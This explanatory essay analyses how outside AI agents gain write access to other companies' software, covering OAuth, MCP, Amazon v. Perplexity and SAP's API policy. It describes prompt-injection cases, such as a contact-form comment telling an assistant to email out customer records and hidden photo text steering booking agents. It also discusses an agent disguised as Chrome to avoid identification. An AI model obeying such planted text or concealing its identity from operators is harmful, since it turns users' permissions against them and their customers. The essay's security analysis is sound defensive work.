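# Outside AI agents that can change data in other companies' software on a user's behalf

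## What is different about an outside agent that can change data

An outside agent is an AI system that works in a company's software on behalf of a user, but that neither the company nor the user made. The user states a goal in ordinary language, and the agent carries out the task, choosing each step based on what it finds, until it decides the job is finished. Many agents only read data, for example to search a mailbox or summarise last month's sales. An agent with write access can also create, change or delete data, send messages and make purchases. Granting that access differs from giving a new employee a password or installing an update from the software's maker.

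Suppose Dana, a sales manager, looks after 400 customer records in her company's customer-management software. Some customers appear twice, so she asks another company's AI assistant to merge the duplicates and email the customers affected. Her login lets her edit, export and delete all 12,000 of her company's records, which is far more access than this job requires.

Dana is the user, the person the agent acts for and whose account it uses. The agent provider makes and runs the agent. The operator runs the customer-records software. Because this is workplace software, there is also a customer organisation, here Dana's employer, which holds the contract with the operator and decides what each employee's login is allowed to do. There is no customer organisation when someone has an agent shop from a personal account.

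For a long time, the account holder was normally also the person at the keyboard, as Zhang and Xu (2026) point out in *Delegation Rights*, an economic analysis of who should control this kind of access. So nobody needed to distinguish the user from whatever was operating the account. Other companies' tools mostly stayed outside the account. Search engines indexed public pages, and browser extensions changed how a page looked on the user's own screen. An agent works inside the account, but Zhang and Xu call its authority "derivative" because it relies on rights Dana already holds, not on any right of its own to enter.

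### How software checks who may do what

Software that holds private data makes two checks before it lets anyone change anything. Authentication establishes who is acting, usually with a password or a company sign-in. Authorization decides what that party may do. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) adds auditability, which means that everyone concerned can inspect the credentials and claims and confirm that nobody has altered them.

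Programs usually get permission to act in other software through OAuth, a standard that lets a user authorize one application to act in another without sharing a password. The user logs in to the operator's software, sees a page listing what the application wants to do, and agrees. The application then receives an access token, a credential that the software accepts as proof of the user's permission. The token carries scopes, which are named permissions such as "edit contacts". People have connected calendar apps to their accounts this way for years. South and colleagues think delegation to agents need not work very differently, but they want it handled with more care because agents are more capable and act with less supervision.

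An agent also has to find out which functions the software offers, and most of the industry has settled on the Model Context Protocol (MCP) for this. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, released MCP in November 2024 and, according to the MCP project's blog, donated it about a year later to a foundation under the Linux Foundation. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports over 400 million downloads of the MCP developer kits a month, a fourfold increase within the year. The US National Security Agency's security guide, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), describes the protocol as the de facto standard.

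With MCP, the operator sets up a server that publishes a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a definition of its inputs. Dana's software might offer one tool for merging contacts and another for sending email. The agent fetches the list, its language model picks a tool and fills in the inputs, and the server carries out the call and returns the result for the model to use. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the MCP specification, describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them based on its own reading of the situation. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a call.

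Dana's request, the tool descriptions and the contents of the customer records all reach the model as text. This makes prompt injection possible, where the agent wrongly treats text in a page, message or file as instructions. For example, a stranger could use the comments box on the company's contact form to tell any AI assistant to export the customer list and send it to a certain address. Dana would see an odd comment, but the agent might obey it, using Dana's permissions. The agent would then be what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate authority on their behalf.

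### Two routes into the software

The orderly route runs through the software's application programming interface (API), the set of functions that an operator publishes for other programs to call. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) lays out the sequence for agents that connect by MCP:

1. The agent sends a request without a token. The server refuses it and replies with directions to the authorization server, the system that issues tokens, and ideally with the scopes that the request needs.
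2. The agent opens a browser window, in which Dana logs in and approves the grant.
3. The authorization server sends back a code, which the agent exchanges for an access token.
4. The agent attaches the token to every request from then on, and the server checks each time that the token is valid and meant for this service and no other.
5. If the agent attempts something outside its scopes, such as writing a file when it may only read, the server should refuse and name the missing scope. The agent can then go back to Dana for a wider grant.

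An operator that follows this sequence knows which application is calling and can restrict it to certain kinds of operation. But authorization is optional in MCP. Many implementations leave out authentication, according to the NSA, and those that include it often fail to separate permission to read from permission to create, update or delete. Some services have no consent page. Their users instead copy a long-lived key into the agent's settings, and that key typically gives the agent full access.

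The other route needs no cooperation from the operator. The agent takes over Dana's browser, where she is already logged in to the customer software. It reads the screen, types in the fields and presses Save. Dana sees no consent page and the agent receives no token, so no scopes limit what it may do. It has the same access as Dana, including all 12,000 records. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards, warns that agents working in this way bypass all the traditional controls that depend on an API.

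To the operator, such an agent looks like an unusually active user. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Authorization use cases and gap analysis*, a working draft addressed to the group that maintains OAuth, note that even OAuth has no standard way to mark a request as coming from an automated agent. Services have to guess from how the browser identifies itself or from unusual traffic. In one example, a man's AI research assistant downloads hundreds of papers through his subscription to an academic database. The database company mistakes this for an attack and locks his account, which stops the agent's work and his own.

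### Four kinds of actor

Operators have long dealt with three other actors that change data: human users who log in, the operator's own code, and conventional third-party integrations. The operator's own code might be a nightly job that deletes expired trial accounts. An integration might be another company's newsletter program that uses an OAuth token to copy each new customer into a mailing list every evening. The table compares an outside agent with these three.

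| | Logged-in human | Operator's own code | Conventional integration | Outside agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses each action? | The person | The operator's developers, in advance | The integration's developers, in advance, within settings the user picks | A language model, while it works |
| Are the steps fixed beforehand? | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Who tested the code? | The operator tested the screens the person uses | The operator | Its maker, sometimes the operator too | The agent provider tested the agent in general; nobody tested this particular run |
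| What can redirect it? | Deceit | A bug or a tampered update | A bug, a tampered update or a stolen token | A bug, a stolen credential, or text in anything it reads |
| How fast does it act? | A few changes a minute | Machine speed | Machine speed | Much faster than a person can follow |
| Whose name is in the log? | The user's | A system process | The integration's, usually with the user's | With a token, usually the agent's application; through a browser, often only the user's |
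| Who can face sanctions? | The person | The operator | The integration's maker | The user or a company behind the agent, never the agent |

An outside agent and the newsletter program may hold identical tokens with identical scopes, and the operator's server will treat their requests alike, but the two produce those requests differently. The newsletter program repeats the same steps each night, and its developers can point to the lines of code responsible. According to Zhou and Zhang's *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), developers of conventional systems fix the sequence of calls in code and keep the controlling logic separate from untrusted data. An agent assembles its sequence of calls as it runs, from text that mixes instructions with outside material.

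In that respect the agent is closer to the human user, who also decides what to do as she works. Fraudsters redirect people too, with phishing emails and false invoices, but Dana knows that a sentence in the comments box came from a stranger with no authority to instruct her, and she works slowly enough to stop after a mistake or two. *AI Identity*, a review of identity standards (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), observes that agents can take irreversible actions at machine speed. An agent that misjudges what counts as a duplicate could repeat the error across all 400 records before Dana looks at the first.

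The log often won't help afterwards because, according to South, current agents are frequently indistinguishable from their users in it. Engineers call this impersonation, as opposed to delegation, where the record shows both the user and the agent acting for them. Otsuka and colleagues cite industry figures showing that 21.9% of organisations treat the agents they run as parties with their own identities, 45.6% run them on shared API keys, and the rest let them use human users' credentials. Companies have a good deal of control over their own agents, so it would be surprising if the records were better for agents that come from outside.

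In the other three columns, the threat of sanctions helps deter misuse. Dana's employer can discipline her, and the maker of the newsletter program risks losing its access and its reputation with the operator's other customers. An agent has no legal personhood, as Otsuka and colleagues point out, so any penalty has to fall on the user or on one of the companies, and each company may have reason to blame another. The US cybersecurity agency wrote guidance with five partner agencies, and its announcement of that guidance lists accountability gaps among the new risks that agents bring (CISA, 2026).

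Some of these differences arise because the agent is an AI, and others because it is an outsider. Operators now build AI features into their own products, and those features may also choose steps at run time and read text that strangers wrote. Chen and colleagues treat these built-in features as a separate class of caller, because a user may be comfortable with the built-in assistant and not with an outside one, or the other way round. They add that the operator's AI typically never passes through the authorization check, so users have nowhere to register an objection to it. A built-in assistant could also ruin Dana's records, but the operator can inspect it, change it or switch it off, which it can't do with an assistant that another company runs.

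### What a login proves and what a code review covers

When Dana logs in and deletes a record by hand, the operator infers from the login that she is Dana and from the click that she wants the record gone. South describes button clicks, form submissions and menu choices as a clear and auditable grant of intent. People do misclick, but software makers have found that clicks reflect intent reliably enough to need little more than an occasional "Are you sure?" prompt.

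When an agent acts for a user, a change made from her account no longer shows that she wanted that change. Dana has said that she wants the duplicates merged, but not whether J. Ortega and Juan Ortega at the same address are one man or a father and son, which of two phone numbers to keep, or whether a customer whose details stay the same counts as "affected" and should get an email. The agent decides each of these questions and acts on its answers in her name. Her login is still valid, but it doesn't establish whether she wanted this merge.

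Adding scopes to a token helps only to a limited extent, because a scope restricts the type of operation but not the data it applies to. "Edit contacts" would usually cover every contact that Dana can edit, including the 11,600 that have nothing to do with her request. *Beyond OAuth* (2026), which proposes permissions tied to a single task, gives the example of a user who sets an agent a spending limit of $500 and then tells it to pay $100. That user has not agreed to a payment of $499. Chen and colleagues similarly distinguish permission in principle, such as authority to book parks, from evidence that the user approved booking this park, at this price, on this date. OAuth provides the permission but has no standard for the evidence.

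Operators have traditionally had a different safeguard for changes made by programs, which is to have someone examine the program first. A reviewer of the newsletter integration can read the code, or at least watch what it does over a few nights, and expect the same behaviour until the next version. An agent's code is essentially a loop that sends the model the text so far, carries out the call it returns, adds the result to the text, and repeats. A reviewer could approve every line and still have no idea whether the model will merge or delete a particular record. Watching the agent do it once isn't enough either. Otsuka and colleagues note that a model may respond differently to the same input, and they conclude that a credential can establish an agent's identity without offering any assurance about its next action.

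Testing still gives some information, but that information is statistical. Suppose an agent handles each record correctly 99.5% of the time, independently of the others. It would make two mistakes on average over 400 records, but a trial on 100 records would turn up no mistakes about six times in ten. A trial on ordinary records would also reveal little about how the agent responds to a record written to mislead it.

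Reviewers can also examine the more stable parts of the system, such as which tools the agent can reach and which limits the server enforces regardless of what the model chooses. But according to the NSA, an MCP server that a user has already approved can often change what it does, or what data it touches, without anyone approving the change. Setting the limits is also difficult, because least privilege, the rule that an actor gets only the permissions its task needs, requires someone to know what the task needs. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US standards institute NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask the public how to apply this rule to an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict when it is deployed. Their planned project focuses on agents inside enterprises and may address external agents from untrusted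 sources later.

### Why writing raises the stakes

When an agent makes a wrong change, other people may base their work on it. If the agent merges the records of the two Ortegas, the next delivery may go to the father and the next invoice to the son, and nobody involved will have reason to suspect an AI assistant. An agent that only reads can also do serious and permanent harm, such as leaking a customer list, but it leaves the records unchanged, so a colleague who opens one an hour later can rely on it.

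Whether Dana can reverse the merge depends on the operator. Some software keeps old versions of each record, and some permanently deletes the phone number that the merge didn't keep. Nobody can recall the emails once customers have read them. Those customers did not agree to any of this and may not know that an agent exists. The same is true of a gym customer in a case that the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) took from news reports. Another person's AI assistant, while booking classes, removed that customer from a waiting list and could not undo it.

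Write access also makes ordinary technical failures more harmful. If the connection drops after the agent sends an email but before the confirmation arrives, the agent cannot tell whether the email went out. If it tries again, the customer may get two emails, whereas repeating a read does no damage. Zhou and Zhang list such retries among the things that make agents hard to control, and the NSA notes that MCP does not itself ensure that a repeated call leaves the result unchanged. Developers of conventional integrations face the same problem but choose a rule for it in advance, whereas an agent's model may choose what to do when the failure happens.

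Permissions to read and write can also combine to allow actions that neither allows alone. Dana's assistant needs to read the records and send email. With both permissions, it can email the records to anyone, even if the operator has withheld the export function. Zhou and Zhang point out that permission to access a document need not include permission to pass it on. A list of scopes that are each reasonable on their own does not enforce that distinction.

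### Four views on granting access

There are four main views on how to let such an agent in, and someone could hold more than one. The first is that the user's permission is enough, so if Dana may do something in the software, she may have an agent do it for her. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) argues for a strong presumption against blocking an agent that has properly authenticated itself. The second is that the software's operator must also agree, because it has to protect its systems and its other customers from what the agent does. The third is that the agent needs its own identity and a delegated credential, so that the operator can verify, as South and colleagues propose, that the caller is an AI agent, which person it acts for, and what that person has allowed. The fourth is that each action must be limited to what the task requires at the moment the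 agent attempts it, regardless of the agent's identity or credentials.

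## The view that the user's permission is enough

People who think the user's permission is enough see an agent as a tool, like a web browser, a password manager or a blind person's screen reader. People don't ask an online shop for permission before using one of those, so on this view Dana needn't ask the operator before using an AI assistant.

The fullest statements of this view come from a lawsuit. Perplexity, an AI company, makes Comet, a browser with a built-in agent, the Assistant, that can shop on Amazon from a customer's account. Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law. In April 2026, civil-liberties groups filed two friend-of-the-court briefs supporting Perplexity. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) wrote *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) with Mozilla and three other organisations. The American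 Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) wrote *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) with the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. In August, an appeals court lifted an injunction against Perplexity. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) shows that the ruling covers only what "access" means in the CFAA.

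These groups were arguing about a criminal statute, so they mainly claim that an operator's objection should not make a user's tool illegal. That is weaker than saying the operator must let the tool in. In an earlier paper on connecting rival services, EFF (2021) wrote that companies "should be able to engineer their products the way they want", but that the law should not help them control everything that happens inside those products. EFF would require only very large companies to build interfaces for outside software that acts for a user, a duty it calls "delegability".

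### A tool in the user's hands

Perplexity's case relies on how its Comet browser works. Comet runs on the user's own computer, and she has to switch its Assistant on. When she asks it to find something on Amazon, it may send Perplexity's servers a screenshot or a copy of the page. The servers send back the next step, and her browser carries it out. Amazon's own expert agreed that Perplexity's computers send no requests directly to Amazon, according to PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* (2026), a report on the company's appeal brief. Perplexity therefore says that it no more accesses Amazon than Apple does when someone shops with Safari. It likens what its servers receive to what a person would see "looking over the user's shoulder". In case the judges disagreed about access, Perplexity also argued that the account holders had authorized the agent to use their own private information, as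 quoted in MediaPost's *Perplexity Battles Amazon Over Shopping Agent Ban*.

The ACLU and the Knight Institute make the same point more generally. They argue that a service that accesses only what the user may access, at her request and with her consent, "stands in the user's shoes", and that legally "it is the user who acts, albeit with the assistance of the tool". They add that a person could do by hand what most automated research methods do, and they quote a court that compared automated copying of web pages to using a tape recorder instead of taking notes.

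Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, an engineer's blog post, explains why the comparison is technically reasonable. A site recognises a logged-in user by a cookie, a string of characters that her browser stores and sends back with each request, so an agent that shares the browser's cookies is "basically the user". The post adds that executives have long had assistants to handle their errands, and that an agent could offer something similar to people who could never afford an assistant.

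Amazon replied that Perplexity's servers send the agent its instructions. MediaPost's *Perplexity Presses Appeals Court To Scrap Amazon Ban* quotes Amazon comparing Perplexity to an arsonist who blames the postman for a mail bomb. Amazon's lawyer also told the court that the shopping stops if someone cuts the connection to Perplexity. Educated Guesswork calls that an accident of engineering, because Perplexity could ship a smaller model that runs entirely on the user's machine, and Amazon would probably be no happier. That seems right, but it also weakens Perplexity's argument, because where the requests come from doesn't establish who is directing them. As the post goes on to say, an agent provider could send a browser instructions that no user had asked for, and the traffic would still come from the user's computer.

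### What operators could do with a veto

EFF warns that Amazon's reading of the law would give companies "veto power" over how the public uses their websites, and that they would use it against competitors. Airlines and other companies have sued for decades to shut down comparison-shopping tools. EFF cites an estimate that undermining airfare comparison let airlines raise some prices by more than 20 percent and cost consumers $7.3 billion a year. Amazon has its own shopping assistant, Rufus, which does not compare prices across other sites.

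Amazon also sells advertising, worth $17.7 billion in the third quarter of 2025, according to PPC Land. Courthouse News' *Amazon wins block against AI-powered shopping assistant* reports that Perplexity told the trial court Amazon was suing because agents "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising". Perplexity also pointed to Amazon's "Buy for Me" feature, an agent that buys from other retailers' sites, often without those retailers' knowledge.

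Perplexity has an obvious interest in this account, and an operator can have both a commercial motive and a real security concern. But the commercial motive exists outside shopping too. If the maker of Dana's customer software sells its own AI assistant, it has a reason to conclude that outside assistants are unsafe. That is a good reason not to let the operator be the only judge, though it doesn't settle whether a particular refusal is justified.

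Perplexity's supporters distrust forced identification for a similar reason. In its letter to Perplexity, Amazon (2025) says that it requires all AI agents to act transparently in its store. It accuses Perplexity of disguising Comet as Google Chrome, and says it added a security measure to restrict the agent after Perplexity refused to change this. Perplexity says in its brief that Amazon wanted the agent labeled in order to block it. The label is the user-agent string, a line of text that identifies a browser to a site. These strings have been unreliable for years because sites treat some browsers worse than others. Educated Guesswork notes that Chrome's own string contains "Mozilla" and "Safari", and that the smaller browsers Vivaldi and Brave often identify themselves as Chrome.

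Copying Chrome's user-agent string so that pages display properly is an old and mostly harmless habit, but it is harder to excuse when an operator has specifically asked whether an AI is making the changes. An agent that the operator can't recognise can also get its user's account locked, as in the academic database example. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* proposes a rule against blocking agents that identify themselves properly, which would remove much of the reason to disguise them. Without such a rule, an honest agent provider risks losing access that less honest providers keep.

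### The danger to ordinary tools

Courts read the CFAA the same way in civil and criminal cases, so a broad reading that helps Amazon in a lawsuit would also help a prosecutor. The court saw this danger for users as well as developers, and EFF's comment on the August ruling quotes the judges' concern that Amazon's approach "could expose users themselves to criminal liability".

The ACLU's blog post *Significant Internet Freedom Issues at Stake in Legal Battle* lists other software that works on pages after a user logs in, including ad blockers, translation tools, screen readers, extensions that change text spacing for people with visual or cognitive disabilities, and popup blockers that can make the web safer for people with photosensitive epilepsy. According to EFF, Facebook threatened the makers of one such tool with liability under anti-hacking laws in 2020. The tool, the Friendly Social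 Browser, changes how Facebook looks.

The ACLU and the Knight Institute object that researchers would be at risk too, because a cease-and-desist letter would be enough to turn an investigation into a crime. Meta threatened legal action against a New York University project in which volunteers used a browser extension to share the political ads Facebook showed them. In a survey of 167 academics and researchers, respondents described more than 100 studies of X that they had cancelled, stalled or redirected, and over half of those interviewed said they feared a lawsuit. The brief also mentions researchers who planned to test hiring sites for discrimination by applying for jobs as fictitious job-seekers, which would mean writing data to the sites as well as reading it.

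However, most of the tools in these lists only read pages or change how they look on the user's own screen. A broad hacking law would cover them because it doesn't distinguish between a screen reader and an agent that deletes records, but other rules can. An operator could admit every screen reader and still require confirmation before any program deletes 400 contacts. So the argument is strong against using criminal law to control access, but much less relevant to whether the user's permission alone should be enough to give an agent write access.

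### Steps the user did not foresee

The most obvious weakness in the comparison with ordinary tools is that an agent has to make judgments of its own. A password manager fills in a password that its user saved earlier, whereas Dana's assistant has to decide whether J. Ortega and Juan Ortega are the same man, and Dana may never learn that the question came up.

Perplexity replies, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), that the Assistant takes every action at the user's direction, so the intent behind it is the user's. EFF adds that the court treated the Assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", which made questions about the AI's own intent irrelevant to the case. Attributing the Assistant's actions to the user may be a sensible way to assign responsibility, since someone has to answer for a merge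 and software can't, but it doesn't show that Dana wanted that merge.

Perplexity's more practical reply is that users must give a separate manual authorization for purchases. That helps, but Perplexity concedes part of the point, because the user's general instruction no longer covers the step with the most at stake. Somebody also has to decide which other steps need confirmation.

An outsider may also make the agent do something the user didn't foresee. Educated Guesswork describes a booking site where one property owner hides text in a photo to steer agents towards that property, and says that nobody has a complete defence against such prompt injection. The post still sides with the user, arguing that ordinary browsers have security holes that let attackers do equally serious damage, and shops don't sue browser makers over them. The comparison is fair for the worst case, but less so for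 how often attacks might happen. As the post acknowledges, a working browser exploit is valuable, so criminals are unlikely to use one for a small theft. But anyone who can fill in a contact form could try an injection on Dana's assistant.

The law professor Orin Kerr has proposed a narrower version of the view, in which a user could delegate anything she may do herself, but only to someone who is legally her agent, with a duty not to act for their own gain. A Harvard Law Review comment, *United States v. Nosal (Nosal II)* (2017), objects that many useful third-party tools support themselves by extracting value from users' data and would fail this test. Kerr's condition would at least exclude the provider of an AI agent that used Dana's access for its own purposes, but it would do little about an honest mistake over the Ortegas.

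### Other people's data

An account often holds information about other people who never gave their permission. McSweeny (2018), in a guest post for Facebook about moving data between social networks, asked whether users should need their friends' consent before taking a friend list elsewhere, and what should happen if a friend refuses. It isn't clear why a user's right to give up her own privacy should let her give up other people's.

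In another guest post on the same site, Bankston (2018) replies directly that "Your social graph is yours", meaning the record of whom you are connected to. Facebook could ask all its users in advance to let their friends export their contact details. EFF admits that opening up services creates new privacy risks, but says legislators should address them with rules on informed consent and on collecting no more data than necessary. It does not trust large companies, which profit from surveillance, to protect anyone's privacy by shutting competitors out. In an article on European rules, EFF says that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, solves the "thorniest problem" because it already sets out when companies need consent. Cory Doctorow, who wrote the 2021 paper with Bennett Cyphers, concedes on his blog Pluralistic that users could in theory pick a worse service that takes their friends'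 data along with their own.

EFF's answer is reasonable where a strong privacy law exists, but its paper describes US consumer privacy law as stunted. Bankston's advance consent would work on a social network, where the friends have accounts and the operator can ask them. Dana's customers have no accounts in her employer's software, so they would never be asked.

Perplexity avoids the difficulty by distinguishing its case from that of Power Ventures, an earlier defendant that lost to Facebook. It says Power Ventures lost because it took third parties' private information without their authorization, whereas everything the Assistant reads on Amazon belongs to the customer who switched it on. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents* likewise defends tools that automate a user's access to "their own information". Neither April brief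 says what should happen when the information is someone else's, and the replies from Bankston and EFF are about copying data out of a service. Nobody on this side has explained why Dana's permission should be enough to change a customer's phone number or send that customer an email.

### An employee's account

Dana's rights in the software also come from her employer. In the *Nosal* case, a woman at a recruitment firm gave her password to former colleagues, who used it to take data for a competing business after the firm had revoked their access. According to the *Nosal II* comment, the appeals court held in 2016 that she "had no mantle or authority" to let them in. If an employee can't authorize people her employer has excluded, she probably can't authorize an AI agent it has excluded either.

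The closest thing to a reply is Judge Reinhardt's lone dissent in the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Nosal*. He argued that a legitimate user's permission could be enough to keep an outsider from violating the CFAA, and warned that the majority was "jeopardizing most password sharing". But his concern was that innocent people might become criminals, and an employee can comply with the CFAA and still break her employer's rules.

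The Harvard comment suggests a middle position. An outsider could rely on a user's permission until the system's owner specifically bans that outsider, so a worker's husband could check her work email unless the company had told him not to. Under this rule, Dana's assistant could start work, and her employer could stop it later. The rule works better for a husband reading email than for an agent that may finish 400 merges before anyone at the company knows it exists. Perplexity, EFF, the ACLU and the Knight Institute have not given their own reply about workplace accounts. Their arguments are about people shopping, browsing and doing research, where no employer is involved.

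### What the view gives Dana's assistant

If Dana's permission is enough, her assistant gets her access to all 12,000 records, and only her instructions limit it to her own 400 customers. The log names only Dana, which is accurate if the assistant is simply a tool she uses, like a keyboard. But if a customer complains about a lost phone number, the employer can't tell whether Dana or the assistant made the mistake, and Dana has no record to show that it was the assistant.

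She could ask for a second login, in the assistant's name, that gives access only to her own customers' records. Her employer would have to approve it, and the operator's software would have to support it.

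## The view that the software's operator must also agree

A second login for Dana's assistant would require the operator's help. Some people think the assistant should need consent from both Dana and the operator to access the software, even without a second login.

The best argument for the second consent is that Dana can accept risks only on her own behalf. Her employer's records usually sit on servers that also serve many other companies, so an agent that sends too many requests can slow the software for those companies' users. SAP, whose software runs finance, purchasing and supply chains at many large businesses, has already had this problem. According to *SAP API Policy Overview* (2026), a report by the SAP customer group ASUG, SAP's software architect Christof Momm told a webinar in June that agents with too little context often work by trial and error, which multiplies their requests.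 In some products, SAP had to slow certain customers' traffic to protect others.

The operator also has to detect stolen passwords. One sign of theft is an account that suddenly edits hundreds of records in a few minutes, and Dana's assistant would look much the same. An operator that can't tell the two apart must either lock out innocent customers, as the academic database did, or ignore a useful warning. Checking the login doesn't help because, as Momm pointed out, bots increasingly log in with valid credentials.

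When a merge goes wrong, Dana will probably ask the operator to bring back the lost phone numbers. If the only backup covers the whole database, restoring it would also erase whatever her colleagues have entered since. An operator that expects to restore lost data has a fair claim to decide which changes an agent may make. It might allow merges only where the software keeps the old records.

These reasons support different demands, though. Heavy load justifies a limit on requests, which can apply equally to agents and ordinary programs. Fraud detection justifies asking agents to identify themselves, and the cost of repairs justifies restricting changes that are hard to undo. It is much less clear that an operator should be free to turn away an agent that meets all those conditions.

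### Amazon's argument

In its dispute with Perplexity, Amazon asked that outside applications identify themselves when they buy things for customers. It argued publicly that these applications should operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part. It compared them to food delivery apps, which work openly with restaurants, and to online travel agencies, which do the same with airlines.

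The demand for openness follows fairly directly from the operator's need to detect fraud. The right to refuse is harder to justify by comparison with delivery apps. A delivery app puts its own business between the restaurant and the customer, whereas an order placed through Comet is still an ordinary Amazon order, and Amazon takes the payment and ships the goods. But Amazon has a stake in what agents order, because it also handles the return when an agent orders the wrong size.

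### SAP's rule

In its API policy published in late April 2026, SAP (2026) prohibits autonomous or generative AI systems that "plan, select, or execute sequences of API calls" from using its APIs, except through routes that SAP has endorsed. The policy also limits everyone to published APIs, used for their documented purposes. It forbids workarounds such as proxies, custom code and impersonation, and it lets SAP slow, suspend or end a customer's access.

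Whether this rule applies depends on who or what chooses the steps. A conventional integration that copies new suppliers into another system every night may use a published API built for that purpose, but an agent that decided to make the same calls would need an endorsed route. CustomerThink's *SAP Draws a Perimeter around Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes "attached" AI, which acts on live business systems, from "detached" AI, such as a chatbot that helps a programmer read SAP's documentation. The clause is aimed at attached AI.

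The policy doesn't list the endorsed routes, but SAP describes them elsewhere. Suppose an outside agent has to change a supplier's payment terms. On SAP's preferred route, the agent describes the change to Joule, SAP's own AI assistant, using Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol agents use to pass tasks to one another. Joule then plans the steps and carries them out.

A customer can instead use the MCP Gateway, an SAP product that turns existing APIs into tools for agents. The customer's developers choose which tools to publish, and each agent that subscribes receives its own limited credentials. The outside agent picks the tools itself, without Joule. SAP also lets the customer connect the agent through an MCP server that the customer runs or gets from another company. According to SAP's architecture guide, the customer must then secure every connection, keep within the APIs' rate limits and take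 full responsibility for the server.

SAP has described these options differently over the year. In May its chief customer officer, Thomas Saueressig, told Techzine (2026) that agents had to go through Joule. By July, ASUG was reporting that SAP had recently added the option of third-party MCP servers but had not yet shipped the Agent Gateway, which was meant to carry A2A traffic. At the end of October, SAP's technology chief, Philipp Herzig, said the company followed an open strategy, with "full interoperability" through its agent gateway (Tredger, *SAP beefs up Business AI Platform and Joule*, 2026).

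The policy doesn't appear to have changed. The April text, version 4.2026a, still bans agents outside the endorsed routes, so Herzig's "open strategy" means more ways to connect through SAP's routes rather than a general right to call its APIs.

The text is also unclear for customers who use their own MCP servers. The architecture guide allows this only if they follow the whole policy, particularly its general controls, which include the ban on agents. SAP presumably regards such servers as endorsed, since its webinar slides list them among its architectures for agents. A company planning to let an agent change its supplier records through its own server would still be wise to get SAP's confirmation in writing.

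Enforcement has been less strict than the wording. According to the slides, the operator will talk with the customer before imposing any restriction and will not block anything automatically. A security patch in June blocked one interface, but that interface was for copying data out in bulk and was unrelated to whether agents may change data.

### SAP's reasons

SAP's fullest defence is a sponsored article on the news site VentureBeat. Anirban Majumdar, who heads the office of SAP's technology chief, says there that SAP built its APIs for programs that people wrote in advance to make calls at a predictable rate for a defined purpose. But an agent may make thousands of calls in a row while it tries to understand the business. Majumdar also cites research showing that most of the MCP servers examined relied on long-lived credentials or had identifiable security weaknesses.

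His most relevant point for write access is that MCP specifies how a model calls a tool, but not the order in which a business process needs its steps or what else a call will set off. An agent might use a valid call to cancel an order without information showing that the warehouse has already packed it. SAP's architecture guide warns that connecting agents to raw transactional APIs without this context creates "a significant risk of incorrect business transactions". This is a real safety argument, and limiting the number of requests wouldn't address it.

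Another part of the defence is about protecting SAP's know-how and has little to do with safety. Majumdar objects that an agent reading sales orders also learns how SAP represents a business, which the company has refined over five decades. Chief executive Christian Klein similarly said on an earnings call, quoted in ERP Today's *SAP API Policy Raises New Questions About ERP Integration and AI Access*, that SAP would not charge customers for access to their own data but would protect "the IP, the domain knowhow sitting in our ERP". SAP may be entitled to protect its know-how, but that gives a customer no reason to think an outside agent is more likely than Joule to damage a supplier record.

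### What customers, partners and analysts object to

The German-speaking SAP user group, DSAG, responded within days. DSAG's *New SAP API Policy* (2026) accepts that SAP has legitimate security concerns, but says the restrictions seem to go beyond what is technically necessary. It mainly complains that customers can't plan. SAP's policy relies on its online catalogue of APIs and its product documentation, and DSAG says SAP has not clearly made either part of the contract. Many members are already running AI pilots without knowing whether they may put them into service. DSAG wants a guarantee that SAP won't change the status of an API unilaterally or retroactively.

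SAP partners who spoke to Techzine anonymously used the terms "lock-in" and "walled garden". Techzine itself objects to sending an outside agent's requests through Joule. After the outside agent has used one model to interpret the user's request, Joule uses another to interpret it again, which adds cost and delay. Joule may also choose different steps on different runs. Saueressig replied that companies should handle fixed, rule-based processes with ordinary automation through the public APIs. But if the request starts with an outside agent, the policy doesn't let that agent call those APIs directly.

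Forrester's *SAP Is Attempting To Become The Gatekeeper Of Enterprise AI* (2026) makes the commercial case against the policy. SAP offered Joule Studio, its tool for building agents, free until the end of 2026, but as of May it had not published what it would charge after that. Customers could therefore build their processes around SAP's routes before learning what those routes cost. Forrester thinks SAP should have charged for its AI products on merit and let rivals compete.

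The suspicion has some basis in SAP's history. Techzine reports that a British judge ruled in 2017 that the drinks company Diageo owed SAP more than £54 million because people using Salesforce had indirectly accessed SAP data. It also cites a DSAG survey in which 3 percent of SAP customers used Joule in production, while 77 percent of those active in AI used Microsoft Copilot. Saueressig disputes those figures, saying that fewer than 100 organisations took part. If the figures are even roughly right, SAP had a strong commercial reason to steer agents towards Joule.

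SAP replies that customers may use any AI platform that connects by an endorsed route, and that A2A and MCP are open protocols. That reply was weak in May, when Saueressig was sending every agent through Joule. It is stronger now that customers can bring their own MCP server instead of buying SAP's gateway, although Momm called this option "their own risk".

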